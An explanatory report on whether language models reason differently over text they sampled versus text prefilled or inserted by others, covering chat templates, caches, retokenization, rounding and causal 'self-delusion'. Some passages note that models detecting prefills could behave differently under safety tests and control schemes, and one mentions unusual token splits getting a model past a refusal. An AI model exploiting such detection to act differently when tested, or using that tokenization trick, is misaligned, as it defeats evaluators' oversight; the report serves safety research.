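# Do Language Models Reason Differently over Text They Generated and Text Inserted by Others?

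## What is being asked, and why identical inputs give identical predictions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, and the tokens the network receives at a given step are its context. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on language models. To write a reply, software draws one token from the computed probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again, often thousands of times. By the end of a long reply, most of the context may be the network's own earlier output.

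Other parties also put words into the context. A user types a question, a search engine returns a page, and a developer or experimenter may write part of the assistant's reply and let the model continue it. A token is "sampled" if the model drew it from its own probabilities during the current run, and "forced" if someone or something else placed it in the context. The question is whether a model reasons differently over sampled and forced tokens, for example by correcting a mistake more readily when it came from someone else.

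Much safety testing depends on the answer. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) points out that evaluators often write text into a model's turn to see whether it will continue bad behavior. Some schemes for controlling an untrusted model also edit or replace its outputs while it works. If models can detect this tampering and behave differently as a result, these methods measure how a model treats tampered text, which may differ from how it treats its own.

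### One chat, one string of tokens

*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) formally defines a next-token prediction model as a function that takes any sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next token. Applying the function repeatedly yields a distribution over whole texts. The sequence is the function's only input, so there is no separate input for who wrote each token.

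Training does not supply one either. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes two ways of running a language model. When the model generates text, it predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has sampled so far. During training, it predicts each token from the true preceding tokens of an existing text, regardless of what it would have produced itself. Training this way is called teacher forcing, and the mismatch between the two modes is called exposure bias. A base model, which has been trained only to predict text, has learned entirely through teacher forcing.

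The network receives a chat as one sequence, although it looks like an exchange between separate parties. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that software turns the list of messages into a single string and adds role markers, special tokens that label each stretch as system, user, assistant or tool text. For example, a string might begin with a marker that opens the system's turn, followed by the instruction "Answer in one word" and a marker that closes the turn. The user's turn comes next, with "What is the capital of Australia?" between its own opening and closing markers. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

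Without that final marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying, according to Hugging Face. Markers differ between models, even between two assistants built on the same base model, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

With the right markers in place, the model will probably sample "Canberra" and then a closing marker. But a developer can write "Sydney" after the last marker, leave the turn open, and have the model continue from there. Text inserted this way, as if the model had written it, is called a prefill. Developers usually use prefills for mundane reasons. Hugging Face's example inserts the first characters of a data record so that the model will answer in that format. Wang and colleagues insert text in three places: the start of the visible answer, a complete earlier turn of the assistant, and the chain of thought, which is the intermediate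 reasoning a model writes before it answers. Tool outputs enter the same string. If the assistant had called a search engine, the result would sit between markers of its own, and every token of it would be forced.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onward return an error when a request prefills the last assistant turn. Developers can still insert invented answers earlier in the conversation, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can insert whatever they like.

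### Why the random draw leaves no trace

If the word "Sydney" appears in the assistant's turn, could the network's next prediction depend on whether the model sampled that word or a developer typed it?

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, split generation into parts in a way that makes the answer easy to see. Leaving aside their rules for stopping, each step $i$ consists of three assignments:

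$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}), \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i), \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} \circ T_i$$

Here $S_{i-1}$ is the text so far, including the prompt. The network, $f_D$, turns it into a distribution $D_i$ over the next token. The sampler, $f_T$, is a separate piece of software that combines this distribution with random noise $U_i$ and returns one token, $T_i$. Only the sampler receives the noise. The last assignment appends the token to the text to form $S_i$. The network receives $S_i$ at the next step, and the new token appears in it only as an entry from the vocabulary.

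*Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (Draxler, Will and colleagues, 2025) describes sampling a token as a lookup. Each token occupies a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 selects the token whose stretch it lands in. If "Sydney" has probability 0.01 and occupies the stretch from 0.98 to 0.99, every $u$ in that stretch produces "Sydney". An ordinary model never receives $u$, and a developer who types "Sydney" puts the same token in the same position without using a random number.

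The key-value cache is another place where sampling might leave a trace. To avoid rerunning the network over the whole text for every new token, the software stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in this cache. Hugging Face's *Cache strategies* describes it as a way of reusing calculations instead of repeating them. The network uses the stored results when processing later tokens through attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier positions. If sampling a token left something in the cache that typing it did not, the predictions could differ between the two cases.

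A language model makes the same predictions from the same tokens, whether it generated them or someone else inserted them. In *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, Magarshak (2026) states a lemma that for fixed weights, and with no randomness inside the network, the cached keys and values at any position are a deterministic function of the tokens up to that position. The proof takes a few lines because every operation from tokens to cache (lookup, projection, attention) is deterministic. The cache therefore encodes the text and holds no information beyond it.

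Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models, ranging from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. They had each model generate 30 tokens once with the cache and once by feeding the entire sequence through the network from scratch at every step, always taking the most probable token. The second method is relevant here because it treats the model's own earlier output as supplied text. All six models produced the same 30 tokens both ways. The models were small and the outputs short, and the team did not test mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A shortcut the team devised for rebuilding the cache gave the wrong position information to layers that attend only to a recent window of text, so it failed on a model made mostly of such layers. Recomputing that model from the full text still produced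 matching tokens.

The model's weights stay fixed during use, so the same tokens in the same positions give the same next-token distribution, whether "Sydney" was sampled or forced. The sampler then draws with fresh noise, independent of the earlier draw, so each possible next token has the same probability in both cases. The same argument applies after each new token is added, so by induction the probabilities match for the whole reply. In practice, the hard part is keeping the inputs identical, because saving and reloading a transcript can alter the tokens.

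By this argument, identical inputs give equal probabilities, but the sampled words can still differ. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that names blue as its favorite color and adds that it is the color of the sea. If we feed back the same text, up to and including "blue", the model may instead thank the user for asking. The probabilities after "blue" are the same in both runs, and the continuations differ because the sampler has drawn new noise. A single pair of runs that diverge is therefore no evidence that the source of the text has an effect, and testing for one requires many runs with generated text and many with inserted text.

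The step about noise fails for a system built by Draxler and colleagues. Their network receives the random numbers as inputs, which lets it predict several tokens at once. But they prove that the past random numbers carry the same information as the tokens those numbers select, so an ideally trained version gives the same probabilities as an ordinary model. An imperfectly trained version could in principle respond to the numbers themselves. Standard chat models don't receive these numbers as input.

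### An answer with one chance in a hundred

To illustrate what forcing does change, suppose that in the geography chat the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.98, "Sydney" 0.01 and "Melbourne" 0.01, and that once "Sydney" is in the assistant's turn, the model corrects itself with probability 0.6.

If the chat is run 10,000 times without interference, the sampler will pick "Sydney" about 100 times, and about 60 of those runs will contain a correction. If it is run another 10,000 times with "Sydney" prefilled, all 10,000 runs will contain the wrong answer, and about 6,000 will contain a correction. The rate of correction, given the error, is 0.6 in both batches, so the difference in totals doesn't show that the model is more alert to errors it did not make. Given the error, the chance of any particular wording of the correction, and of anything that comes after it, is also the same in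 both batches. Prefilling increases how often runs contain the error, from one in a hundred to all of them, without changing how the model behaves after it.

The fair comparison is between the forced runs and the 100 free runs in which the same word came up by chance. A rarer mistake, with a probability of one in a million, would need about 100 million free runs to yield 100 examples, which is one reason experimenters insert errors.

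Sampling settings can make this comparison impossible. Many systems adjust the network's raw probabilities before sampling. They may sharpen or flatten the distribution, using a setting called temperature, or cut off its tail. With top-p sampling, as Chatzi and colleagues describe it, the sampler considers only the most probable tokens whose combined probability passes some threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, only "Canberra" remains, so the model never samples "Sydney". If "Sydney" is prefilled, the network still computes its next prediction from the tokens by the same function, but there are no sampled cases to compare with the prefilled ones.

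### Four ways the source can still matter

An experiment that finds a difference between a model's own words and inserted ones must have changed something besides the source. There are four candidates: the markers or other text around the words, the probability the model assigned to the words, the stored internal state, and the training that shaped how the model reacts to any of these.

Markers and surrounding text are the parts of the input that are easiest to change by accident. The same sentence under a user marker and under an assistant marker makes two different inputs, so the argument above allows a model to treat them differently. Smaller differences can matter too. Wang and colleagues found that their evaluation software had added hidden tags to text from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, when it reloaded saved messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited those tags as a sign that the messages were not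 its own, and removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing such text. With reasoning models, prefilling can also change the text before the answer. Hugging Face notes that prefilling the visible answer closes the reasoning block before generation starts. A prefilled "Sydney" may therefore follow an empty chain of thought, while a sampled "Sydney" would follow several paragraphs of argument that led to it.

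Improbable text is the subtler case. A token's surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it beforehand, measured in nats. In the geography chat, "Canberra", with probability 0.98, has a surprise of 0.02 nats, and "Sydney", with probability 0.01, has 4.6. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty as the probability-weighted average surprise over the possible next tokens, which here is about 0.11 nats. The surprise of "Sydney" is about forty times that average, whether the model generated the word or someone else inserted it.

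Text is on-policy if the model would plausibly produce it in a given context, and off-policy if the model would be unlikely to. Either kind can be written by the model or by someone else. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) took the opening "Haggis is" from a model's own reply to a request to describe haggis, where the words are on-policy. They then placed the same words after the request "Think of a food". The words are off-policy there, even though the model wrote them, because it might well have chosen another food. A "Canberra" inserted into the model's reply is on-policy, even though the model didn't write it. Inserted text tends to be off-policy because people insert what the model would not have said, so an experiment that compares it with ordinary output varies both the source of the text and its probability.

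A model's stored state can differ from what the visible tokens would produce only if someone alters the model's internals. Qasim and colleagues asked one small model which language people speak in France, then overwrote its internal activations with those from a question about the capital of Australia. The model answered "Canberra", whichever of its 30 layers they overwrote. Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a test closer to this report's question. They prefilled a model's answer to "Think of a food" with text about haggis, then asked whether anyone had prefilled the answer, and the model correctly said yes. Next they replaced the cached keys and values for the user's words with ones computed from a request to describe haggis. The model then said no, although the visible text was the same. Researchers can also separate the state from the text by steering a model, that is, adding a chosen vector to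 its activations.

Post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, changes the model's weights, so the model may start responding to markers, surprise or stored state that it previously ignored. Asvin G. and Lindsey followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through successive stages of training. The base version was no more certain when processing its own text than when processing other models' text. After the first stage of post-training, a gap in certainty appeared, but only under the assistant marker. No amount of training, however, can make a network of this kind respond to a difference that is absent from both its input and its stored state. There may still be good reason to want a model to be sensitive to whether it wrote a text. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that an agent should not treat its own actions as evidence about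 the world in the way it treats outside observations.

### How well any detector could do

Although identical inputs give identical predictions, a model can detect insertions to the extent that inserted texts differ on average from the texts it would have written. Probability theory limits how much this difference helps.

Imagine a judge who knows both sources exactly. Let $P$ be the model's distribution over the next $n$ tokens in some context $c$, and $Q$ the distribution of whoever might be inserting text there. For a given text the judge adds up, token by token, the log-likelihood ratio

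$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{Q(x_i \mid c, x_{<i})}{P(x_i \mid c, x_{<i})}$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. A positive total favors insertion. When the text really does come from the inserter, the expected value of each term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_{v} Q(v) \ln \frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}$$

with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The expected total is therefore $n$ times the average KL divergence per token, the average being over positions and over the inserter's texts. Tokens in a text depend on one another, but this does no harm, since each term already takes the preceding tokens into account. For text that the model wrote, the evidence runs the other way at a rate of $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ per token, which is usually a different number.

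Small differences per token add up over a long text. At an average of 0.05 nats per token, 100 tokens give an expected total of 5 nats, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of $e^5$, or about 148. A judge who starts with even odds and sees a text with exactly this ratio should put the odds of insertion at about 148 to 1.

Those odds belong to one text and are not an error rate. A common measure of overall success is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted texts the judge flags and the share of the model's own texts the judge passes. Let $A$ be the set of texts that the judge flags. Then

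$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,Q(A) + 1 - P(A)\,\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,Q(A) - P(A)\,\big]$$

The total variation distance between the two sources is defined as the largest value of $Q(A) - P(A)$ over all sets $A$. The best balanced accuracy is therefore one half plus half this distance, and the judge reaches it by flagging every text with a positive $\Lambda$.

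The accuracy that 5 nats allows depends on how the evidence is spread. If it comes from many small and roughly independent differences, the totals form a bell curve whose variance is about twice its mean, and the best balanced accuracy is around 94%. An inserter could instead match the model perfectly in 99 texts out of 100 and, in the remaining one, write something to which the model gives a probability of about $e^{-500}$. The average would still be about 5 nats, but the judge would have no evidence in 99 of the 100 texts, so the best balanced accuracy would be 50.5%.

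Research on detecting AI-generated text has found the same limit using a slightly different measure. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues put an upper bound on any detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. The survey *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives this bound as $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}^2$, where TV is the total variation distance. An AUROC of 0.9 therefore requires a distance of at least 0.55. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that a detector using the likelihood ratio attains the bound. It also shows that more independent samples make detection easier, because the distance between two differing sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows.

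The geography chat shows that forced text can be detectable even though identical inputs give identical predictions. Suppose a developer forces "Sydney" in half of all runs. The total variation distance is 0.99, and a judge who flags every "Sydney" achieves a balanced accuracy of 99.5%. The judge is wrong only in the 1% of free runs where the model sampled "Sydney". Likewise, a model asked whether it wrote the word must give each answer with the same probability whether "Sydney" was sampled or forced. The model also has less information than the judge. Its own predictions give it some information about $P$, but it has to guess $Q$, so measured detection rates should fall below the ceiling.

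When the inserted text is a fresh sample from the same model, in the same context and at the same settings, $P$ and $Q$ are identical. Every term of $\Lambda$ is then zero, however long the text is, and no detector can do better than chance. This holds only if the experimenter doesn't select among samples. If the experimenter draws ten continuations and keeps the one with a mistake, $Q$ changes, and a detector can again do better than chance.

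## Saving a transcript and running it again

Suppose a user asks an agent (a language model that works by calling tools) which of two drafts in a folder to keep. The model reasons in hidden text, calls a command-line tool to list the folder, and receives the names "plan.txt" and "plan_final.txt". It reasons more and answers "Hello! Keep plan_final.txt." The software saves the session as text. The next day, it loads the text and the user asks "Why?"

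A reloaded session usually doesn't give the network exactly the same input as the original. If it did, the model would treat the two identically. Developers of reinforcement learning systems have studied the reasons for the mismatch closely. In this kind of training, an inference engine has the model generate attempts at a task, called rollouts. Every training step then involves a replay, because a separate program, the trainer, runs the rollouts back through the model and adjusts the weights to make the tokens of successful ones more probable.

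### The same words in different tokens

A tokenizer, the software that turns text into tokens, always splits a given text the same way. But several token sequences can decode to the same text, and the model may sample one that the tokenizer would never produce. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), "Hel" is token 3, "lo" is token 7 and "Hello" is token 4. If our agent began its answer with tokens 3 and 7, the saved text begins with "Hello", and the tokenizer turns that into the single token 4 when we reload it. The input is now one token shorter, so every later token moves one position earlier. *T1* (2026) points out that one displaced token changes the conditions for every later prediction.

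The developers of Agent Lightning, a framework for training agents, call this problem retokenization drift in *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the blog of the inference engine vLLM. In their example, a model may generate "HAVING" as the tokens "H" and "AVING", but tokenizing the text again may split it into "HAV" and "ING".

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often this happens. They sampled 2,048 rollouts from each of four models in each of three settings, then decoded and re-encoded them. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had the highest rate, with about 5.2% of its rollouts on school math problems coming back with different tokens. Outside that model's math rollouts, the rate never exceeded 0.4%. The differences affected at most 0.08% of the sampled tokens in any setting.

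An unusual split can be one of the few signs in the input that a model sampled the text. A developer who types "Hello" always gets token 4, so tokens 3 and 7 indicate that a model sampled the word, unless someone inserted the token numbers directly. Unusual splits account for fewer than one token in a thousand, so this clue is usually missing.

Dong and Qin cite earlier research that found models largely robust to unusual token splits, except that an unusual split of a harmful request can get a model to answer when it would refuse the standard split. They also tested the effect on training by deliberately splitting about one token in 25 while Qwen2.5-0.5B learned three-digit addition. This moved the weight update about 0.56 times as far as replacing the whole batch of rollouts did, but the splitting rate was some fifty times the highest natural rate in their audit. In longer training runs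 on math problems, with a tenth of the tokens split, the version with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. At natural rates, retokenization probably has a negligible effect on most single answers.

Developers of training systems avoid it anyway by saving the token IDs, the numbers that identify the tokens. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return these IDs along with the text. The Miles training system, which LMSYS describes, keeps a growing list of IDs for each session and tokenizes only new messages. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes the same solution.

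Even a system that keeps the token IDs sometimes has to change a sampled token. GLM-4.7 ends its turn by sampling the marker that opens the next turn, and it may sample a user marker when a tool result is about to arrive. Miles then overwrites the marker and excludes that position from training. Training systems also record who wrote each token. In *T1*, a mask identifies the tokens that the model sampled so that the model learns only from those, but the network never receives the mask.

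Reloading is more likely to alter our agent's tool call than its greeting, because the text can change too. In an example from LMSYS, a model writes the call compactly, as `{"name":"bash","arguments":{"cmd":"ls"}}`. The software parses this into a structured object, then adds a space after every colon and comma when it writes the object back into the prompt. Dong and Qin constructed nine cases of this kind, and the text changed in all nine.

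Extra spaces rarely change the meaning, but Agent Lightning's developers say some parsers also correct invalid syntax. If the model wrote a broken call, the reloaded transcript may contain a valid one under the assistant's marker. An experimenter testing whether the model notices its own mistake would then be using a transcript without the mistake.

### An answer without its reasoning

When the user asks "Why?", the best explanation may be in the hidden reasoning, perhaps in a remark that "final" suggests a later draft. Whether the model still has that reasoning depends on the provider and the version.

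According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models in both lines keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep it only for the current turn, so they still have it when the folder listing arrives but lose it once the user sends a new message. OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5.6, whose models include reasoning from previous turns by default, while earlier models leave it out.

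LMSYS reports that the default chat templates of two open-weight models, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, remove all reasoning before the last user message. Some agent software labels terminal output as user messages, so these templates remove the earlier reasoning every time the agent runs a command.

Saving only the readable text loses the reasoning, even for models that would normally keep it. Anthropic's interface returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, and any readable version is a summary written by a different model. If a researcher pastes that summary into a new conversation as the model's earlier thoughts, the model receives text that it never sampled.

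Sending the encrypted reasoning back works only under certain conditions. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on the newest Claude models, changing an earlier message causes an error unless the developer chooses to have the affected reasoning removed. If the transcript moves to an unlinked account, the software drops the reasoning and continues without an error. Anthropic does this to stop other companies from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. OpenAI's software also removes reasoning from GPT-6.2 and later models if someone edits the text before it.

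These rules complicate experiments. Suppose a researcher changes "plan_final.txt" to "plan_old.txt" in the folder listing and replays the session to see whether the model notices. The edit may also remove all the reasoning that followed the listing, so the experiment changes two things at once.

Losing the reasoning can also turn a model's own words into off-policy text. Suppose the model gave "Keep plan_final.txt" a probability of 0.95 after its reasoning, but would give it only 0.3 without it. The answer's total surprise rises from 0.05 nats to 1.2, even though the model wrote that exact answer.

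An accident at Anthropic suggests that the effect on behavior can be large. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to the company's coding agent on March 26, 2026, that was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user resumed an idle session. Because of a bug, the software cleared it on every turn from then on. The agent kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. The company attributes these symptoms to the missing reasoning, although this was not a controlled experiment and two other changes were hurting quality around the same time.

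### Different rounding

Even if the replay has every token right, including the hidden ones, the results may differ slightly. A language model computes many long sums for every token, and because computers store numbers with limited precision, the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

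A server usually processes requests from several users together, in a batch. The batch size affects how the processor divides each sum into parts, so the same request can give slightly different numbers on a busy server and on a quiet one. These small differences can change the model's answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token. The answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

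Rounding can also differ between generating a text and rereading it. When a model generates its thousandth token, the results for the previous 999 are already in the cache, but when it rereads the text, it may process all thousand together. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example of software that works in blocks of 32 positions and handles cached and new positions separately. With 80 cached positions and 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached positions and two for the new ones. If all 128 positions are new, it needs four blocks, so it adds the numbers in a different order.

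A model generates its own words one at a time but can read inserted words in parallel, so the way a text arrived can leave a physical trace. This trace varies with the software and the server load, and it can't identify the author when a model's own text is reloaded. Experimenters can avoid it by supplying both kinds of text as prompts to the same engine, or by using software that fixes the order in which numbers are added. When Thinking Machines Lab used such software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The software is slower, though. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

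Whether a rounding difference changes a word depends on how close the competition was. Before computing probabilities, the network gives each token $v$ a score, $z_v$, called a logit. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest scores, and $\tilde z_v$ the score after a small disturbance. *RebaseKV* (2026) proves, for errors from outdated caches, that the top token stays the same if

$$|\tilde z_v - z_v| < \gamma/2 \quad \text{for every token } v.$$

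The same reasoning applies to rounding. If rounding moves each score by less than half the gap between the leader and the runner-up, the leader stays ahead. Random sampling has no such threshold, but if no score moves by more than $\varepsilon$, each probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$, or about 2% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

The differences can be larger when separate programs generate and reread the text. According to *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), the programs may use different precision, and some inference engines compress the cache to save memory. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, run with the same weights in an inference engine and a trainer. The inference engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". When the trainer reread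 the sentence, most of the probabilities nearly matched, but after "states" its most probable token was a colon with line breaks, at about 56%, rather than "that".

Small mismatches can accumulate during training. In the same paper, a larger Qwen3 model with an ordinary inference engine improved at first, but its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With an engine that matched the trainer exactly, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753. Replaying one transcript involves no weight updates, so errors cannot build up in this way. A rounding difference will usually have no visible effect, but if it changes a token early in a long answer, the rest of the answer may differ too.

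Mixture-of-experts models have another weakness, because a numerical difference can send a token through different parts of the network. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes saving these routing choices with the token IDs. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists replaying them as one way to reduce the mismatch.

### State that the text does not contain

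*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains that saving a cache and loading it again is harmless, apart from rounding, if the new text begins with the same tokens. Ordinary servers check for this match. For example, according to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), vLLM divides the input into blocks of 16 tokens by default and reuses a block only if its hash, a digital fingerprint, matches a stored one.

A cache from another context can carry information that the visible text lacks. *RebaseKV* lets an agent start writing from an outdated cache to save time while the software computes the correct one, so the agent's first words may depend on something other than its current prompt. Once the correct cache is ready, the software can compare the two sets of scores. If the condition above held at every step and the agent always took the top token, it wrote the same words it would have written from the correct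 cache.

Steering creates a similar problem. Suppose a researcher steers our agent with a vector for caution while it writes its answer, then stops steering before the user asks "Why?" The vector affected the later layers as they processed the answer, so their cached keys and values still reflect it. If the session continues with that cache, the model can respond to the steering after it has ended. If the researcher reloads only the text, the steering can affect the model only through the words it chose earlier. The difference can be large. In the haggis test described earlier, replacing part of the cache reversed the model's answer about whether someone had prefilled its reply.

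Some newer models also pass continuous internal states from one step to the next. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a model in which each step receives a list of numbers from the previous step as well as the latest token. These states are available while the model writes. When it reads a prompt in a single parallel pass, no position can wait for the one before it, so a learned constant replaces the states. The same words can therefore leave different results in the cache depending on whether the model generated or read them. The model can recover the states from the text by processing it token by token, or by making a second parallel pass that uses the states predicted in the first. The second pass is enough for the cache but doubles the computation needed to read the prompt.

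Looped models, which run the same layers several times for each token, can create a similar gap. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) describes models that can use different numbers of loops to read a prompt and to process tokens during generation. In one small model, raising the number of generation loops from 1 to 10 cut the average surprise per token from 3.47 nats to 1.82, while extra loops over the prompt stopped helping after about five. If the loop counts differ, the cache for a generated sentence can differ from the cache for the same sentence read back as a prompt. The gap should shrink if reading and generation both use enough loops for the results to settle.

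## The two-box problem: should a model learn from its own actions?

Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind argue that a model should reason differently about words it sampled and words someone else supplied, if it can always tell which are which. An informed person's choices can reveal something about the world, but a model's own choices give it no new information. A model trained to predict informed people may miss this difference and treat its own guesses as knowledge, an error they call self-delusion.

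Their smallest example is a game called prize-or-frog. One of two boxes, chosen with equal probability, holds a prize, and the other holds a frog. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize. An expert who knows $\theta$ always opens that box. For many games, we record the box $a$ that the expert opened and its contents $o$, but leave out $\theta$. Then we train a model on the records.

The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with probability 1, which is correct because this expert never opens the wrong box.

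Now suppose the model chooses the box instead of the expert. It has no information about $\theta$, so it samples box 1 or box 2 from its own predictions with equal probability. If it samples box 1, its input contains "box 1" where the expert's choice used to be, and it again predicts a prize with probability 1, as it would for box 2. The correct probability is 1/2. More records of the expert would not help, because the model's predictions about the expert are already perfect.

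### Observing an action and setting one

Causal inference distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates this with a farmer's sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. If we see that the sprinkler has run for ten minutes, we learn something about the season, and therefore about how likely rain is. If we turn it on for ten minutes ourselves, the pavement gets just as wet, but we learn nothing about the season. Conditioning on an observed running time $d$ gives $P(s \mid d)$, where $s$ means that the pavement is slippery. Intervening to set the running time to $d$ gives $P(s \mid \mathrm{do}(d))$.

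In the box game, $\theta$ plays the part of the season. It is a hidden common cause, or confounder, because it influences both the expert's choice and the contents of the chosen box. When the model picks a box by coin toss, $\theta$ no longer influences the choice. The two predictions are

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 0 = 1$$

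$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

They differ only in what the action implies about $\theta$. After the box is open, the beliefs about $\theta$ are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

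The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would choose $a$. A model should include it when the expert acted and drop it when the model itself acted. The factor for the outcome stays in both formulas, so the model can still learn from the effects of its actions. For example, if the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, the second formula correctly gives probability 1 to box 2. The first formula gives zero for both boxes because no expert ever found a frog, so it provides no answer.

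### A failure that raises confidence

Ortega and colleagues also describe a longer game with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm only 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

Suppose a model that has learned from this expert pulls arm 3 at random and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the choice multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 0.6/0.1, or 6. The loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. Together they double the odds, and the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 0.20 to 0.33, even though the only real evidence was the loss. If the model counts only the loss, the probability falls to 0.08.

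In one run of 20 rounds, a model that treated its past actions as the expert's pulled arm 3 nineteen times, although arm 1 was best. It won five times. Two of the three such runs settled on a wrong arm. In three runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it explored more and ended up mostly pulling arm 1.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested the same kind of game more thoroughly, with 100 trials of 2,000 steps at each setting. At some settings, the learner that treated its own actions as if they were the expert's repeated an arbitrary first choice indefinitely, so it was right only one time in five. At others it matched the expert, and a small change in the expert's error rate or in the reliability of the feedback could switch it from one outcome to the other. The arithmetic above suggests why reliability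 matters: if the arms gave a reward with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a failed pull would multiply the odds by 6/9 and so reduce the learner's confidence. The learner that dropped the factor matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

### A guessed author

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from text. A user asks a model who wrote a research paper. The model doesn't know and guesses Maxwell, so the context now contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. In the training data, such statements are good evidence because the people who write them have usually looked at the paper.

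Suppose four people are equally likely to have written the paper, and informed writers name the right one 95% of the time. If a librarian names Maxwell, the model's probability that he wrote it should rise from 25% to 95%, but it should stay at 25% if the model only guessed his name. A model that treats the two cases alike may guess Maxwell and then describe his career as confidently as someone who had checked who wrote the paper.

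The same rule applies when several parties contribute to a text. Suppose a user supplies the first and third words, $x_1$ and $x_3$, and the model samples the second, $x_2$. Let $\theta$ now stand for whatever informed writers know or intend that the text doesn't reveal. According to Ortega and colleagues, the model's belief should be

$$P(\theta \mid x_1, \mathrm{do}(x_2), x_3) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x_1 \mid \theta)\,P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2)$$

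The user's words count as evidence about $\theta$. The model's word doesn't, although it still helps to interpret the user's next one.

This argument describes what a model should do, which may differ from what a real network does. It also assumes that the model chose its words using only information it still has. In the derivation by Swamy and colleagues, the learner's actions depend on the hidden variable only through the visible history. A reloaded transcript can break this assumption. If the model found Maxwell's name in reasoning that the software has since deleted, its old answer is evidence, because it preserves information that is no longer in the context.

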